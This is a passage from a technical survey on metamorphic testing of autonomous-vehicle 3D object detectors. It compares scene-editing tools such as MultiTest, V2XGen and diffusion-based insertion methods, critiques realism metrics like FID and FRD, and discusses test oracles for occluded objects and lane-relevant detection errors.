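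The result looks good near the original viewpoints but becomes blurred or broken farther away. It also keeps the original lighting, so a car moved from sunlight into shade still looks sunlit. Several groups therefore pass the rendered video through a diffusion model to repair it.

*HorizonForge* (Wang, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) trains such a model on pairs of flawed and clean videos. To make each flawed video, it reconstructs a recorded street, renders it along a slightly shifted path, builds a second reconstruction from those imperfect images, and renders that along the original path. The model learns to turn the flawed video back into the real recording. To insert a vehicle, the user describes it in words, and existing AI models turn the description into a picture and then into a 3D mesh. *HorizonForge* merges the mesh with the Gaussians by comparing their depths, and the diffusion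 model then redraws the video.

On 109 edited driving scenes, HorizonForge had an overall FID of 33.2, compared with 44.4 for the same kind of Gaussian reconstruction without the diffusion step. FID measures the distance between features of generated and real images, so lower is better. In a user study, people preferred HorizonForge's videos in 456 of 501 comparisons. A model that repaired each image separately produced noticeable flicker and had an FID of 75.8. Insertion was much harder for HorizonForge than removal, with an FID of 117 compared with 29. A GPT model rated how well each edit had worked, and insertions averaged 5.9 out of 10.

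Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage*, focus on blending a new 3D vehicle into a rebuilt street. They make training examples by replacing a real car with a generated 3D car at the same place, then train a video diffusion model to recover the real recording. The two cars must line up closely, or the diffusion model would learn to shift cars as well as light them. They first match the generated car's position, heading and size to the original in 3D, then correct the remaining offset by comparing the two cars' boxes in the images.

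Mirage adds shadows and consistent lighting, and its inserted vehicles came closer to the real ones than those of R3D2, an earlier method that processes each frame separately. Mirage also flickered less than R3D2, but plain insertion, with no diffusion step, flickered least. On full images, plain insertion scored 7.4 on a measure of inconsistency between frames, against 10.0 for Mirage and 11.3 for R3D2. A diffusion model has to redraw a vehicle's shape and surface, which a rigid 3D model keeps automatically from frame to frame.

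Rebuilding and redrawing the street also affects the comparison in a metamorphic test. If the source test is the original recording and the follow-up test is a redrawn video, every car has changed a little, so a detector might stop detecting an unedited car because of the redrawing. The tester can avoid this by passing the unedited scene through the same process and using the result as the source test.

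### Filling in a vehicle with a diffusion model

In *DriveWeaver*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2026) insert a vehicle into video without a finished 3D model of it. They blank out the area where the vehicle should appear, and a diffusion model fills that area in, guided by a coloured point cloud. To make the cloud, they take LiDAR points from a real car, give each the colour of the matching pixel in the camera image, and combine points from several frames. They then draw the cloud as it would look at each position along the new path. The points fix the car's pose and rough shape, and the diffusion model supplies the missing surface, lighting and shadow.

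Video models can usually generate only a short clip at a time. If each clip continues from the last, small errors build up and the car may slowly change shape or colour. For a video of 193 frames, DriveWeaver first generates every fourth frame, 49 in all, in a single pass, which sets the car's appearance for the whole video. It then fills in the remaining frames in four shorter segments.

On long videos from the Waymo dataset, DriveWeaver had an FID of 17.5 (lower is better), compared with 57.0 for HUGSIM, which inserts ready-made 3D cars. The comparison is imperfect because FID here measures the edited videos against the originals, which don't contain the inserted car. HUGSIM did slightly better on geometric consistency, which Jiang and colleagues measured by rebuilding the edited videos in 3D. Its cars are rigid objects, so they keep the same shape from one frame to the next.

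Another advantage of the rigid car for testing a 3D detector is that its correct box is known exactly. A diffusion model is guided by the pose but might still draw the car slightly too small or too far to one side. Jiang and colleagues can also convert a generated car into Gaussians for faster rendering, but they switch off the LiDAR depth check for that part of the scene because the generated car has no precise depth to check against.

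*MObI* fills in the camera image and the LiDAR scan together. It treats the scan as a second image, with 32 rows for the laser beams and a distance and an intensity in each pixel. One diffusion model processes both images, and its camera and LiDAR parts exchange information at several stages to help keep the two versions of the object consistent. The model also receives the object's 3D box as it would appear to each sensor. MObI then pastes the new object into the original image and scan, leaving most of the scene unchanged.

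The edited LiDAR scan must be precise. MObI compresses the scan before the diffusion model works on it, and an encoder designed for photographs shifted the points on objects by a median of 45 cm. Several changes to the encoder reduced the error to 3.7 cm, still more than the roughly 2 cm error of a typical LiDAR. In MObI, the agreement between camera and LiDAR is also learned, whereas in MultiTest it comes from using a single 3D model for both sensors.

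### A plausible car that is no longer the recorded one

Generated vehicles can look convincing but still be wrong in a way that matters for testing. Hu, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Making the World React Realistically*, while building a simulator in which other vehicles respond to the car under test. When one of these vehicles cuts in or turns, the camera may see a side that the original recording never showed. Two existing methods, Asset Harvester and World Engine, generate a complete 3D car from the recorded pictures and replace the original with it.

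Hu and colleagues compared the results with real images left out of the reconstruction, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a pixel-by-pixel measure that is higher when two images are more alike. In the areas that contained vehicles, the plain Gaussian reconstruction scored 17.05 dB, World Engine 15.97 dB and Asset Harvester 15.24 dB. The squared error was therefore roughly 30% higher with World Engine and 50% higher with Asset Harvester than with the plain reconstruction. The generated cars looked plausible, but they had overwritten details that the camera had recorded.

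Their own method keeps the recorded parts of the car and adds Gaussians from a generated car only where the original has holes. It also estimates how well the recording supports each Gaussian's colour from the directions that matter, and weakens unreliable colours. This raised the score to 17.97 dB. The comparison used real camera positions, which favours methods that preserve what those cameras recorded. For a side that no camera recorded, a generated surface may be the only option.

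If the generator changes a moved car's paint, windows or bumper, the detector could fail because of that change rather than the move. As with LiDAR scans, testing the altered car at its original position can separate the two causes.

Hu and colleagues also found that most reconstructions keep a car's lights as they were recorded, so a car that brakes in the edited video may show no brake lights. When they made the lights follow each car's actions, the planned path of one driving model, Alpamayo 1.5, changed by more than 10 cm in 24% of the scenarios. A detector that only draws boxes, and makes no driving decisions, may be less sensitive to lights.

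### Which methods have tested detectors

Unlike MetaOD, MultiTest and V2XGen, the newer image methods come mostly from simulation research, where the aim is to produce training data or test how a car drives.

| Method | What it edits | Use |
|---|---|---|
| MetaOD | Single photographs | Tests of eight 2D detectors |
| MultiTest | A camera image and its LiDAR scan | Tests of three fusion detectors, one LiDAR detector and one camera detector |
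| V2XGen | LiDAR scans from several vehicles | Tests of six cooperative 3D detectors |
| ReactBench-AD | Images from several cameras and moments | Tests of six driving models |
| Hu and colleagues' simulator | Camera video | Tests of driving models |
| Mirage, HorizonForge and DriveWeaver | Camera video | Data generation |
| MObI | A camera image and its LiDAR scan | Data generation, with perception tests as an intended use |

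The one camera-only detector in the MultiTest experiments returns 2D boxes, so the experiments don't show how a camera-only 3D detector responds to a rendered car. Such a detector is the most vulnerable to a wrong size or a missing shadow. ReactBench-AD's images would suit a test of one well, since the position of each inserted object is known and the rest of the image stays the same.

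## How is the realism of edited scenes measured?

An edited scene can be realistic in three senses. It is physically possible if its objects could be where they are, with cars' wheels on the road and no cars overlapping. Its sensor data are realistic if a LiDAR or camera could have recorded them, with the right point spacing, lighting and noise. It is typical if drivers would often come across it.

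A scene can meet one of these standards and fail another. A car skidding at 30° across its lane is possible, and good ray casting gives it realistic points, but few drivers see one. A car standing 25 m ahead is typical, but its data are unrealistic if the tester only shifted the points recorded from a car at 15 m. Rare scenes can be useful tests, but impossible scenes and faulty data give misleading results. Most published scores measure only how closely the data resemble recordings.

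### The distance behind FID and FRD

The usual scores are the Fréchet inception distance (FID) for images and the Fréchet range distance (FRD) for LiDAR scans. Both compare a set of edited scenes with a set of real ones. A trained neural network first turns each image or scan into a list of numbers, called features, that describe its content. FID uses Inception-v3, a network for classifying photographs, and FRD uses RangeNet++, a network that labels LiDAR points. The tester then computes the mean of the features in each set and their covariance, which describes how much they vary and how they vary together. The score is

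d² = ‖μ_r − μ_e‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_e − 2(Σ_r Σ_e)^½),

where μ is the mean, Σ is the covariance matrix, and r and e stand for the real and edited sets. Tr, the trace, adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. A lower score means that the two sets are more alike.

With one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose the feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the real scenes, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 in the edited ones. The means contribute (0 − 1)² = 1. The standard deviations contribute 1 + 4 − 2√(1 × 4) = (1 − 2)² = 1, so the distance is 2. Strictly, this is a squared distance, which is what FID and FRD both use.

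A score of 0 doesn't guarantee that the edited and real scenes look the same. If the feature is −1 in half of the edited scenes and 1 in the other half, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If its values in the real scenes follow a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation, the score is 0, even though real values are most common near 0 and no edited scene has a value there.

The choice of features matters as much as the formula. *Geometric Refinement and Distributional Alignment for Sim2Real Roadside LiDAR Detection* (2026) describes a version of a related score, the Fréchet point cloud distance, that is calculated from only the mean and covariance of the points' coordinates. These amount to nine numbers, so a shapeless cloud of points that matched the real scans on all nine would receive a perfect score. The synthetic scans were too compressed, by 19.8% in height, and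 stretching and shifting their points improved the score more than generating better scans did. The paper argues that this corrected a real error, because none of the other realism measures got worse.

The number of scenes also affects the score, and small sets tend to push it up. *CrossLiDAR* (2026), which generates LiDAR scans, computes FRD from 10,000 scenes. Gao and colleagues use 200 scenes to evaluate MultiTest, and Guo and colleagues use 50 from each driving scenario to evaluate V2XGen. Inception-v3 usually provides 2,048 features, whose covariance matrix has about 2.1 million different entries, too many to estimate reliably from 200 images.

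Even two sets of real data are some distance apart. *Solution for UCF UrbanTwin LUMPI Track* (2026) reports this effect for another measure, the earth mover's distance, which is based on how far the points of one cloud must move to form the other. Synthetic scans scored 1.857 against real ones, while random samples of 10,000 real points scored about 0.9 to 1.0 against each other. The comparisons by Gao and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues have no such baseline, so they can rank tools tested on the same scenes but don't show how far any tool is from the best possible score.

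### Agreement between the image and the point cloud

FID and FRD each cover one sensor, so an image and a scan could both score well while showing a car in different places. Gao and colleagues therefore devised a measure called modality consistency (MC). They take the smallest box around an inserted car in the point cloud, project it onto the image, and compute its IoU with the car's 2D box there. For n inserted cars,

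MC = (1/n) × Σ IoU(image box, projected box).

Perfect alignment may still score below 1, because the outermost LiDAR points rarely lie exactly on the car's edges. For the rear of a car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high at 20 m, KITTI's LiDAR records about 30 columns and 10 rows of points. A box drawn tightly around these points is about 1.71 m wide and 1.35 m high, which gives an IoU of 0.86. At 40 m, the same calculation gives 0.74. An average score slightly above 0.8 may therefore be close to the maximum.

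The measure also misses some errors in heading, distance and size. A car facing the camera and one facing away can fill the same rectangle, so a heading that is wrong by 180° can go undetected. A car that is twice as far away and twice as large can also fill the same rectangle.

Other checks compare the images in more detail. *AETHER* uses a neural network to repair its rendered images, which could move a car out of line with the LiDAR scan. To test for this, *AETHER* measured how far the pixels of each road user moved during the repair and found a median of 0.05 pixels. The same method measured 2.1 pixels when an image was deliberately shifted by 2, so it would have caught a shift of that size. *SceneCrafter* (2025), which edits scenes seen by several cameras, checks whether the images are consistent by comparing the areas where the cameras' views overlap.

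### Five ways to insert a car

Gao and colleagues compared five ways of adding cars to 200 KITTI scenes. Four of them insert either a rendered 3D model or a car copied from another recording, and place it either at random or at a position on the road found by MultiTest. The fifth uses MetaOD for the image and TauLiM for the point cloud. Lower FID and FRD and higher consistency are better.

| Method | FID | FRD | Consistency |
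|---|---|---|---|
| Copied car, random position | 106.13 | 148.24 | 0.31 |
| Copied car, on the road | 107.62 | 115.62 | 0.30 |
| Rendered car, random position | 91.34 | 111.14 | 0.83 |
| Rendered car, on the road (MultiTest) | 86.89 | 88.87 | 0.82 |
| MetaOD and TauLiM combined | 65.57 | 133.61 | 0.01 |

MultiTest has the lowest FRD, 40% below that of copied cars in random positions. Putting the cars on the road lowered FRD by 20% to 22%, and rendering them instead of copying them lowered it by 23% to 25%.

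Of the three measures, only FRD clearly penalised impossible car positions. Moving cars from random positions onto the road made FID slightly worse for copied cars and improved it by only 5% for rendered ones. Consistency didn't change, since a car that floats in both the image and the scan is still consistent.

MetaOD has the best FID in the table, although it doesn't adjust a car's size for distance. Gao and colleagues point out that MetaOD adds one object per image, whereas MultiTest may add several. When MultiTest inserted only one car, its FID fell to 62.53, slightly better than MetaOD's. This explains the result, but it also shows that FID is a flawed measure of realism, because a tool can score better by changing less of the image. A tool that changed nothing would probably score better than all five.

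Gao and colleagues also asked 16 people to rank four versions of each of 20 scenes, presented in random order, by how natural the image looked, how natural the point cloud looked, and how well the two matched. All 16 had at least a master's degree in computer science or software engineering, and seven had worked on autonomous driving for more than two years. On all three criteria, more of them preferred MultiTest's version than any other, and its lead over the second choice was statistically significant (p < 0.0001).

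The four versions combined either copied or rendered cars with either random or road positions. The participants never saw the combination of MetaOD and TauLiM, which had the best FID. Three of the four versions had a known defect: a random position, a copied car whose image and scan often didn't match, or both. The rankings show that people noticed these defects. The participants had no real scenes to rank against MultiTest's, so the study didn't test whether anyone would mistake its scenes for real ones.

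### One, two and three edits

Guo and colleagues compared V2XGen with a combination of earlier tools that edit each vehicle's scan separately. It used MultiTest for insertion, plain removal of points for deletion, and LiRTest for moving, turning and resizing. They made one, two or three randomly chosen edits to each scene and repeated the experiment five times. They used two datasets, V2V4Real, recorded with 32-beam LiDARs, and V2XReal, which has 64-beam scans of busy urban areas. The table gives the average FRD.

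| Dataset | Edits per scene | V2XGen | Earlier tools | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2V4Real | 1 | 186.6 | 199.5 | 6% |
| V2V4Real | 2 | 204.9 | 239.2 | 14% |
| V2V4Real | 3 | 232.2 | 281.2 | 17% |
| V2XReal | 1 | 24.7 | 52.5 | 53% |
| V2XReal | 2 | 45.9 | 65.5 | 30% |
| V2XReal | 3 | 65.6 | 79.8 | 18% |

V2XGen scored better in all nine scenarios for each dataset, whatever the number of edits. Guo and colleagues report average reductions of 29.7%, 22.1% and 17.6% for one, two and three edits. The advantage shrinks with more edits on V2XReal but grows on V2V4Real. With one edit, the reduction is about 53% on V2XReal and about 6% on V2V4Real, so the 29.7% average describes neither dataset well.

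Much of the distance on V2V4Real probably does not come from the edits. A straight line fitted to V2XGen's three averages gives about 160 at zero edits, as does one fitted to the earlier tools' averages. The distance also varies widely between streets. With one edit per scene, V2XGen's FRD was 121.8 in one V2V4Real scenario and 241.5 in another. If every V2V4Real score includes a fixed amount unrelated to the edits, the percentages understate how much better V2XGen's edits are there. The estimate is rough, since the same calculation on V2XReal gives different values at zero edits for the two methods. Scoring the unedited scenes would show how much of the distance is unrelated to the edits.

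FRD rises with the number of edits because each one adds artificial content. On V2XReal, V2XGen scores 65.6 after three edits, worse than the 52.5 that earlier tools score after one, but this doesn't show that its individual edits are worse. A fair comparison has to keep the number of edits fixed. *R3D2* (2025), which blends 3D vehicles into driving images, makes a similarly controlled comparison using FID, scoring vehicles turned by 0, 10, 20 and 180 degrees. Vehicles reconstructed from recordings lost quality quickly even at small angles, whereas complete 3D models stayed fairly stable.

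Guo and colleagues recruited 22 people for their user study from computer science departments at four universities. Of these, 14 had more than a year's experience with autonomous driving or communication between vehicles. The participants judged five scenes for each of the five edits, from the viewpoints of two vehicles. For every edit, more participants preferred V2XGen, and the difference was again significant (p < 0.0001).

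Because only two methods were ranked, the result depends heavily on the alternative. For deletion, V2XGen only had to look better than an alternative that left an empty gap where the car had been. People may also overlook errors that matter to a detector, such as the surplus points on a car that LiRTest has moved away from the LiDAR.

### One bad scene in a good set

A Fréchet distance measures the realism of a whole set, so it can't show that any single scene is realistic. Suppose a tester edits 200 scenes, and a feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 both in the real data and across 199 of the edited scenes. In the last scene, a car floats in the air and the feature has a value of 5. The edited set then has a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 1.058, so its distance from the real data is only 0.004. If the detector misses the floating car, the tester records a failure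 on an impossible scene even though the set's realism score is almost perfect.

The edited part of each scene is also small. A car at 20 m returns about 300 points in a scan that may contain 100,000. Scores for the whole scan therefore depend mostly on points the tester did not change.

*LiDARCrafter* (2025), which generates LiDAR sequences, supplements FRD with scores for individual objects. One is a trained detector's confidence in the generated objects. ReactBench-AD's developers similarly checked that a 2D detector could find the objects they inserted. Such checks work well for training data, but a tester who uses them to select tests discards realistic cars that are hard to detect, as happens with V2XGen's filter.

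Buburuzan (2025) runs a better-controlled detector test in *Reference-Guided Diffusion Inpainting For Multimodal Counterfactual Generation*, the dissertation that presents MObI. MObI regenerates an object where the sensors recorded it, and Buburuzan compares an existing 3D detector's results on the original and regenerated versions. The object's position, distance and surroundings stay the same, so any difference in the results must come from the regeneration.

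*AETHER* applies the same idea to camera position. Its rendered images get worse as the simulated car moves sideways from the recorded path. *AETHER* measures a driving model's AP for detecting objects when the car is a given sideways distance from the path, then divides it by the model's AP on the path. It treats the images as reliable as long as this ratio is at least 0.9 and the car's heading is within 10° of the recorded one. The sideways limit was 3 m for the driving model UniAD and 2 m for another model, VAD.

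The ratio leaves out any loss on the path itself. In a comparison on 17 scenes, UniAD's mean AP was 0.380 on real images and 0.265 on *AETHER*'s images from the recorded positions, a drop of 30%. VAD's fell by 16%, from 0.202 to 0.170. UniAD's ratio of 0.94 at 3 m therefore reflects only the small further loss from leaving the path.

The same experiment shows that FID can be a poor guide to how a detector will respond. *AETHER* adds the image-repair network to a reconstruction method called OmniRe. The repair made the images much more realistic by the standard measure, cutting FID from 47.2 to 16.9. VAD's mean AP rose from 0.107 to 0.170, but UniAD's barely changed, from 0.263 to 0.265.

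### Does poor realism explain the lower AP?

If a detector's AP falls on edited scenes, the edits may have created hard traffic situations or bad data. To try to rule out bad data, Guo and colleagues paired the FRD values from both datasets with the AP of each of their six detectors and computed Spearman's rank correlation for each detector. This correlation is 1 if both quantities always rise together and −1 if one always falls as the other rises. It was negative and statistically significant for all six detectors. They conclude that they found no evidence of unrealistic changes that systematically reduce AP.

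The result doesn't support this conclusion. A high FRD means low realism, so a negative correlation means that detectors did worse on less realistic data. Harmful errors in the edits would produce the same pattern. For example, if a detector had an AP of 60, 56 and 52 on three hypothetical test sets with FRDs of 190, 210 and 230, the correlation would be −1. It would be −1 whether AP fell because gaps and misplaced points caused more and more detection errors or because the later sets had more hidden cars.

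The correlation doesn't prove that the edits were harmful either. Each extra edit raises FRD and may also make the traffic harder to detect, so FRD and detection failures could rise together even if flaws in the data had no effect on the detectors. Combining two datasets also complicates the result, because their FRDs differ for reasons unrelated to the edits. A positive correlation would have been more reassuring, since it would have meant that the detectors failed most on the most realistic data.

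A more direct test would be to make the same edits to the same scenes with V2XGen and with the earlier tools, so that the traffic is equally hard in both versions. If a detector did worse on the cruder version, flaws in the data would be the likely cause, and the size of the difference would show how much they matter.

### What drivers find realistic

*AutoMT* measured realism with absolute ratings instead of rankings. Fifteen licensed drivers aged 18 to 60 watched 118 pairs of original and edited videos and rated the realism of each edited video on a five-point scale. The mean rating was 3.61 and the median 4, and 64.5% of the videos scored above neutral. Agreement among the drivers was only fair, with a kappa of 0.27, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

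All 118 videos had already passed automatic checks, such as whether the requested change was visible. Only 40.7% of *AutoMT*'s tests from Germany and 47.9% of those from California passed these checks. If the sample is representative, between a quarter and a third of all the generated tests were both valid and realistic to the drivers.

The drivers' reasons for low ratings show that they were judging several things at once. The question itself mentioned both visual quality and consistency with the original video. When *AutoMT* added a group of pedestrians and removed some trees, drivers objected that the scene was no longer the same. In another scene, a driver called a pedestrian on the road unrealistic because people rarely walk there. The developers reply that this is a rare but valid case, and the sort of scene they want to generate. The ratings would have been more useful if drivers had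 been asked separately whether a scene was typical and whether it was possible.

Automatic measures provide little information about whether a scene is typical. *CrossLiDAR* comes closest, with top-down maps, averaged over many scenes, of how often each area around the car contains points. Comparing the maps for real and generated scans would show if a tool often puts cars where recordings rarely show anything. But the comparison would miss a car facing the wrong way, because it fills the same space as one facing the right way, and averaging would hide an odd combination of objects in one scene.

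### Checking the geometry directly

Some physical errors are easier to measure without a neural network. Li, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *DecoupleGS*, a driving simulator built from Gaussians, check whether vehicles sink into the road. They choose N points at the bottom of a vehicle, follow them over T frames, and compute the ground penetration rate:

GPR = (number of points below the ground) / (N × T).

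With four points and ten frames, there are 40 checks. If one corner dips below the road in three frames, the rate is 3/40, or 7.5%.

Unlike FID, this measure applies to a single vehicle and shows which frame contains the error. But it counts a corner 1 mm underground the same as one 50 cm underground, and it gives a car hovering 2 m above the road a perfect score of 0. A tester would also need to measure the gap under the wheels.

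The score also depends on the estimated height of the ground. Li and colleagues estimate this from the heights of the background Gaussians in a vertical column, giving more weight to the less transparent ones. They use the same estimate both to place the vehicles and to compute the penetration rate, so if it is 30 cm too high, every car passes despite floating 30 cm above the real road.

*AETHER*, from the same university, shows that such errors occur. It compares several estimates of the ground's height with LiDAR points collected along the route. Estimates based on the centres of Gaussians or on vertical columns were wrong by 0.3 to 1.9 m. *AETHER*'s own method computes the ground from rendered depth and corrects it using the height at which the recording car's wheels touched the road. Its error was 5.2 cm in the corridor where that car drove and 14.5 cm elsewhere. The LiDAR points were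 also used to build the reconstruction, so they aren't a fully independent reference, but comparing the ground with them is still a stronger check than comparing a car's position with the surface used to place it.

Li and colleagues also measure how far vehicles drift from the centre of their lane. The average was 5 cm with their map-based correction and 48 cm without it. Again, the correction and the measure both rely on lane centres. A low value shows that the correction works as intended, but it can overstate how realistic the traffic is, because real drivers cut corners and change lanes.

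How accurate the ground must be depends on what the test measures. *AETHER* reports that replacing its ground with a coarser one changed whether a simulated drive ended in a collision in 3% of cases for UniAD and 2% for another driving model, TransFuser. Repeating the full simulation changed the outcome in 5% and 6% of cases, respectively, so the coarser ground had no detectable effect. But counting collisions can miss small errors in position. A car that stands 20 cm too low could shift a 3D detector's box by 20 cm without causing a crash.

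## When does a broken relation show a fault in the detector?

A detector reports a parked car 35 m away in a recorded scan. A tester inserts a new car at 20 m, and the checking program lists the parked car as missed. The detector may have a fault. But the new car may hide the parked one so completely that no detector could find it. The edit may have left an error in the scan that no LiDAR would record, such as a hole in the road. Or the detector may still find the parked car but draw its box 10 cm further to one side, which lowers the IoU from 0.52 to 0.48, so the program counts the car as missed.

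Faulty edits can also make a detector look better than it is. *How Multi-Modal LLMs Reshape Visual Deep Learning Testing?* (2024) sets three conditions for an edited image: the intended change must appear, everything else must stay the same, and the whole image must look realistic. If an edit meant to rotate a car leaves it unchanged, the tester may conclude that the detector can handle rotated cars. If the edit also changes something else, the tester may mistake a correct response to that change for a detector fault.

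### Cars that are too well hidden

In MultiTest, Gao and colleagues ignore any object that is more than 90% hidden. This rule can exclude a near car yet keep a distant one that has far fewer LiDAR points. A car in full view returns about 1,200 points to KITTI's LiDAR from 10 m away, but only about 75 from 40 m. If an inserted van hides 91% of the near car, roughly 108 points remain, and MultiTest ignores the car. If the van hides 89% of the distant car, about eight points remain, but missing the car still counts as an error.

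A tester could check how often the detector finds recorded cars with about as many lidar points as the car it missed. If it finds 95% of recorded cars with about 100 points, missing a car with that many points at 10 m is suspicious. If it finds only 20% of those with eight points, missing such a car at 40 m is normal.

How a test should treat hidden objects also depends on the system being tested. Hoss (2023), in *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects*, gives the example of a cyclist behind a truck. A detector that works on a single scan can't find the cyclist. But a complete perception system may have tracked the cyclist before the truck got in the way, or its radar may reach underneath the truck. Ignoring hidden objects would then conceal a real fault. The miss may still not matter if the planning software already assumes that someone could be behind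 the truck.

In cooperative perception, one vehicle may see a car that is hidden from another. Guo and colleagues count an "occlusion perception error" when the system fails to detect an object that is at least partly hidden from the ego vehicle, which receives the shared data. They set no minimum for how much of the object must be hidden, so a missed car counts even if only 1% of it is behind a lamp post and the detector missed it for another reason. They also count a partly hidden car that the system detected but placed badly, with an IoU of 0.5 or less.

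V2XGen's ranking of tests is more selective. For each missed object, it computes

score = O_ego × (1 − O₁) × (1 − O₂) × …,

where O_ego is the share of the object hidden from the ego vehicle, and O₁, O₂ and so on are the shares hidden from the other connected vehicles. If a car is 95% hidden from the ego vehicle but only 10% hidden from a second vehicle, the score is 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.86. If it is 80% hidden from the second vehicle as well, the score drops to 0.19. V2XGen adds up these scores, combines them with a similar score for distant objects, and keeps the scenes with the highest totals. This favours failures in which the shared data clearly showed the missed car.

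Because of the multiplication, the score falls to zero if a third vehicle can't see the car at all, even though the second vehicle still has a clear view. The system is just as much at fault for missing the car, but the miss no longer helps the scene rank highly.

### Filtering edits with a second detector

Guo and colleagues redo an edit unless a single-vehicle detector finds the edited car in at least one scan, which makes the remaining failures stronger evidence of a fault in the detector. If the cooperative system misses a car that can be detected from one vehicle's scan alone, it has probably lost information while combining the scans, and bad rendering is a less likely explanation.

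But this filter also removes realistic cars that are hard to detect, which distorts the miss rate. Suppose rendering errors make 40 of 1,000 inserted cars impossible to recognise, and another 60 are realistic but so difficult that the single-vehicle detector misses them in every scan. Suppose also that the cooperative system misses all 100, plus 90 of the other 900.

| Cars counted | Missed | Miss rate |
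|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 190 | 19.0% |
| The 900 that pass the filter | 90 | 10.0% |
| The 960 realistic ones | 150 | 15.6% |

The last row gives the miss rate the tester wants to know. The test overstates this rate without the filter and understates it with the filter.

The filter checks only the edited car, so a hole in the road could still cause the detector to miss a neighbouring car. It also lets through unrealistic cars that are easy to find, such as one with far too many points for its distance. A tester could keep the discarded scenes and inspect a sample by hand to see how many contain rendering errors and how many reveal a real weakness.

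### Errors that would not change the driving

Some detections fail an IoU test but are good enough for driving. In another of Hoss's examples, the detector finds only the rear end of a truck. If the truck is 12 m long and the box covers the last 5 m, the IoU is 0.42 and the centres are 3.5 m apart. The detection fails both an IoU threshold of 0.5 and a centre-distance limit of 2 m, although it covers the part of the truck that a car behind has to avoid.

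In *Safety-Critical Oracles for Metamorphic Testing*, Speth, Trien and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to pick out the dangerous failures. They interviewed industry experts about defects, used their answers to derive seven kinds of edit, and ran half a million tests on five LiDAR detectors with two datasets. About 48,000 tests failed under the usual IoU criteria, but only 342 failed under an oracle called "shift out of ego lane". At ten minutes per failure, a tester would need 8,000 hours to examine the first group and 57 hours to examine the second.

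The ego lane is the strip of road that the self-driving car is expected to follow. The oracle reports a failure when the edit causes another road user's box to shift out of this strip. The planner could then treat the lane as clear and drive into the road user. Speth and colleagues also propose an oracle for boxes that shift into the lane, a shift that could make the car brake for no reason.

The table applies a simple version of the first oracle. The lane is 3.5 m wide, so its edges are 1.75 m from its centre line. A box counts as inside if any part of it overlaps the lane. Each detected car is 4 m long and 1.8 m wide. The IoU compares the boxes before and after the edit, viewed from above.

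| Car's box before the edit | Shift after the edit | IoU | IoU test at 0.5 | Lane test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly in the lane, 0.6 to 2.4 m left of the centre line | 1.2 m left | 0.20 | Fail | Fail |
| Parked at the edge, 1.7 to 3.5 m left | 0.1 m left | 0.89 | Pass | Fail |
| Straight ahead in the lane | 2 m farther away | 0.33 | Fail | Pass |
| In the next lane, 2.6 to 4.4 m left | 0.7 m left | 0.44 | Fail | Pass |

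The fourth car shows the kind of failure that the lane test is meant to remove. The second shows that the test can be too sensitive at the lane's edge, where a shift of 10 cm is enough for a failure. The test misses a real danger with the third. If the car ahead has stopped, a detector that places it 2 m too far away could cause a collision, but the test doesn't count this as a failure because the box stays in the lane.

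The oracle may also overlook errors involving road users who haven't entered the lane yet, such as a pedestrian about to step off the kerb or a car about to merge. Hoss warns of the same risk when testers exclude areas away from the road, since a pedestrian there may be running towards the junction. The outcome also depends on the predicted lane, which is uncertain if the car might turn. Because the rule compares two positions, a tester has to decide separately how to treat a car that disappears from the output. The 342 failures are a good place to start, but the drop from 48,000 doesn't prove the others were harmless.

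Pham, Yang and Yang (2025) used a similar standard in *On the Robustness Evaluation of 3D Obstacle Detection Against Specifications*, when they fed detection errors into two programs that predict where other cars will go. A car 1.73 m wide in the middle of a 3.6 m lane is 0.935 m from the lane line, so they considered a larger sideways error likely to affect the planner. The average error was below 0.3 m for both programs, but the largest 1% of errors included one of 9.77 m. In simulation, some of the large errors made Apollo stop briefly for no reason, although it kept to its planned path.

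Tests on a real car suggest that the size of a detection error is a poor guide to its consequences. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, altered the live LiDAR data of a Volkswagen Passat while it drove itself at 20 km/h along a street with parked cars. In their earlier tests on recorded data, randomly thinning the points preserved only 74% of the original detections on average, yet the car completed the route with thinning at its strongest setting. Impulse noise preserved 96%, but the car failed at all three noise settings, colliding with an obstacle at two of them.

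Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco noticed that vehicles briefly vanished from the detections, which may have kept the planner from settling on a path. Hoss had suggested that a tester might reasonably ignore a single missed frame if the detector runs often enough. The failed drives are a reason to be careful with that exception. However, the software on this car groups nearby points into objects by a geometric rule, without a neural network, and the experiment used a single street, so the results may differ for the detectors that MultiTest and V2XGen test.

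### When two missing points change the output

An inserted car can contain small rendering errors, and even very small errors can change a detector's output. In SORBET, Pham and colleagues imitated the errors a LiDAR makes in normal operation by applying 15 kinds of small change to each of 3,769 KITTI scans. They ran five detectors on the changed scans and found that removing two points was enough to reduce detection.

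The two detectors most sensitive to missing points, PointRCNN and Apollo's detector, add up the confidence of all the points in a region and report an object only if the total exceeds a threshold. If a car's total is just above the threshold, losing one point can push it below, and the detector then stops reporting the car even though the evidence for it has barely changed.

In another test, they moved every point in the scan by up to 2 cm, within the sensor's specified accuracy. This changed the number of objects that PointRCNN detected by up to 17.5%, compared with at most 3.1% for TED, the most robust of the five. A 2 cm shift usually moved or resized a box by 10 to 16 cm, five to eight times as much, but a car's box that moves 16 cm along the road still has an IoU of 0.92 with its old position.

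Many rendering errors are larger than these changes. MultiTest's convex hull can delete more than two background points that a real beam would have reached, and a wrong beam angle can move a whole row of points by several centimetres. Two of SORBET's results are especially relevant to edited scenes:

- Errors in the same direction did more harm than random ones. When Pham and colleagues moved an object's points randomly, following a bell curve, 2.3% of the boxes from a detector called PointPillar changed by more than 10 cm. When the movements all had the same direction, 5.3% did. A badly calibrated virtual LiDAR would also shift a car's points in one direction.
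- Points outside an object affected its detection. Random noise across the whole scan changed PointPillar's number of detections by 6.1%, while the same noise on labelled objects alone changed it by 3.2%. A badly filled gap could therefore affect cars that the tester never edited.

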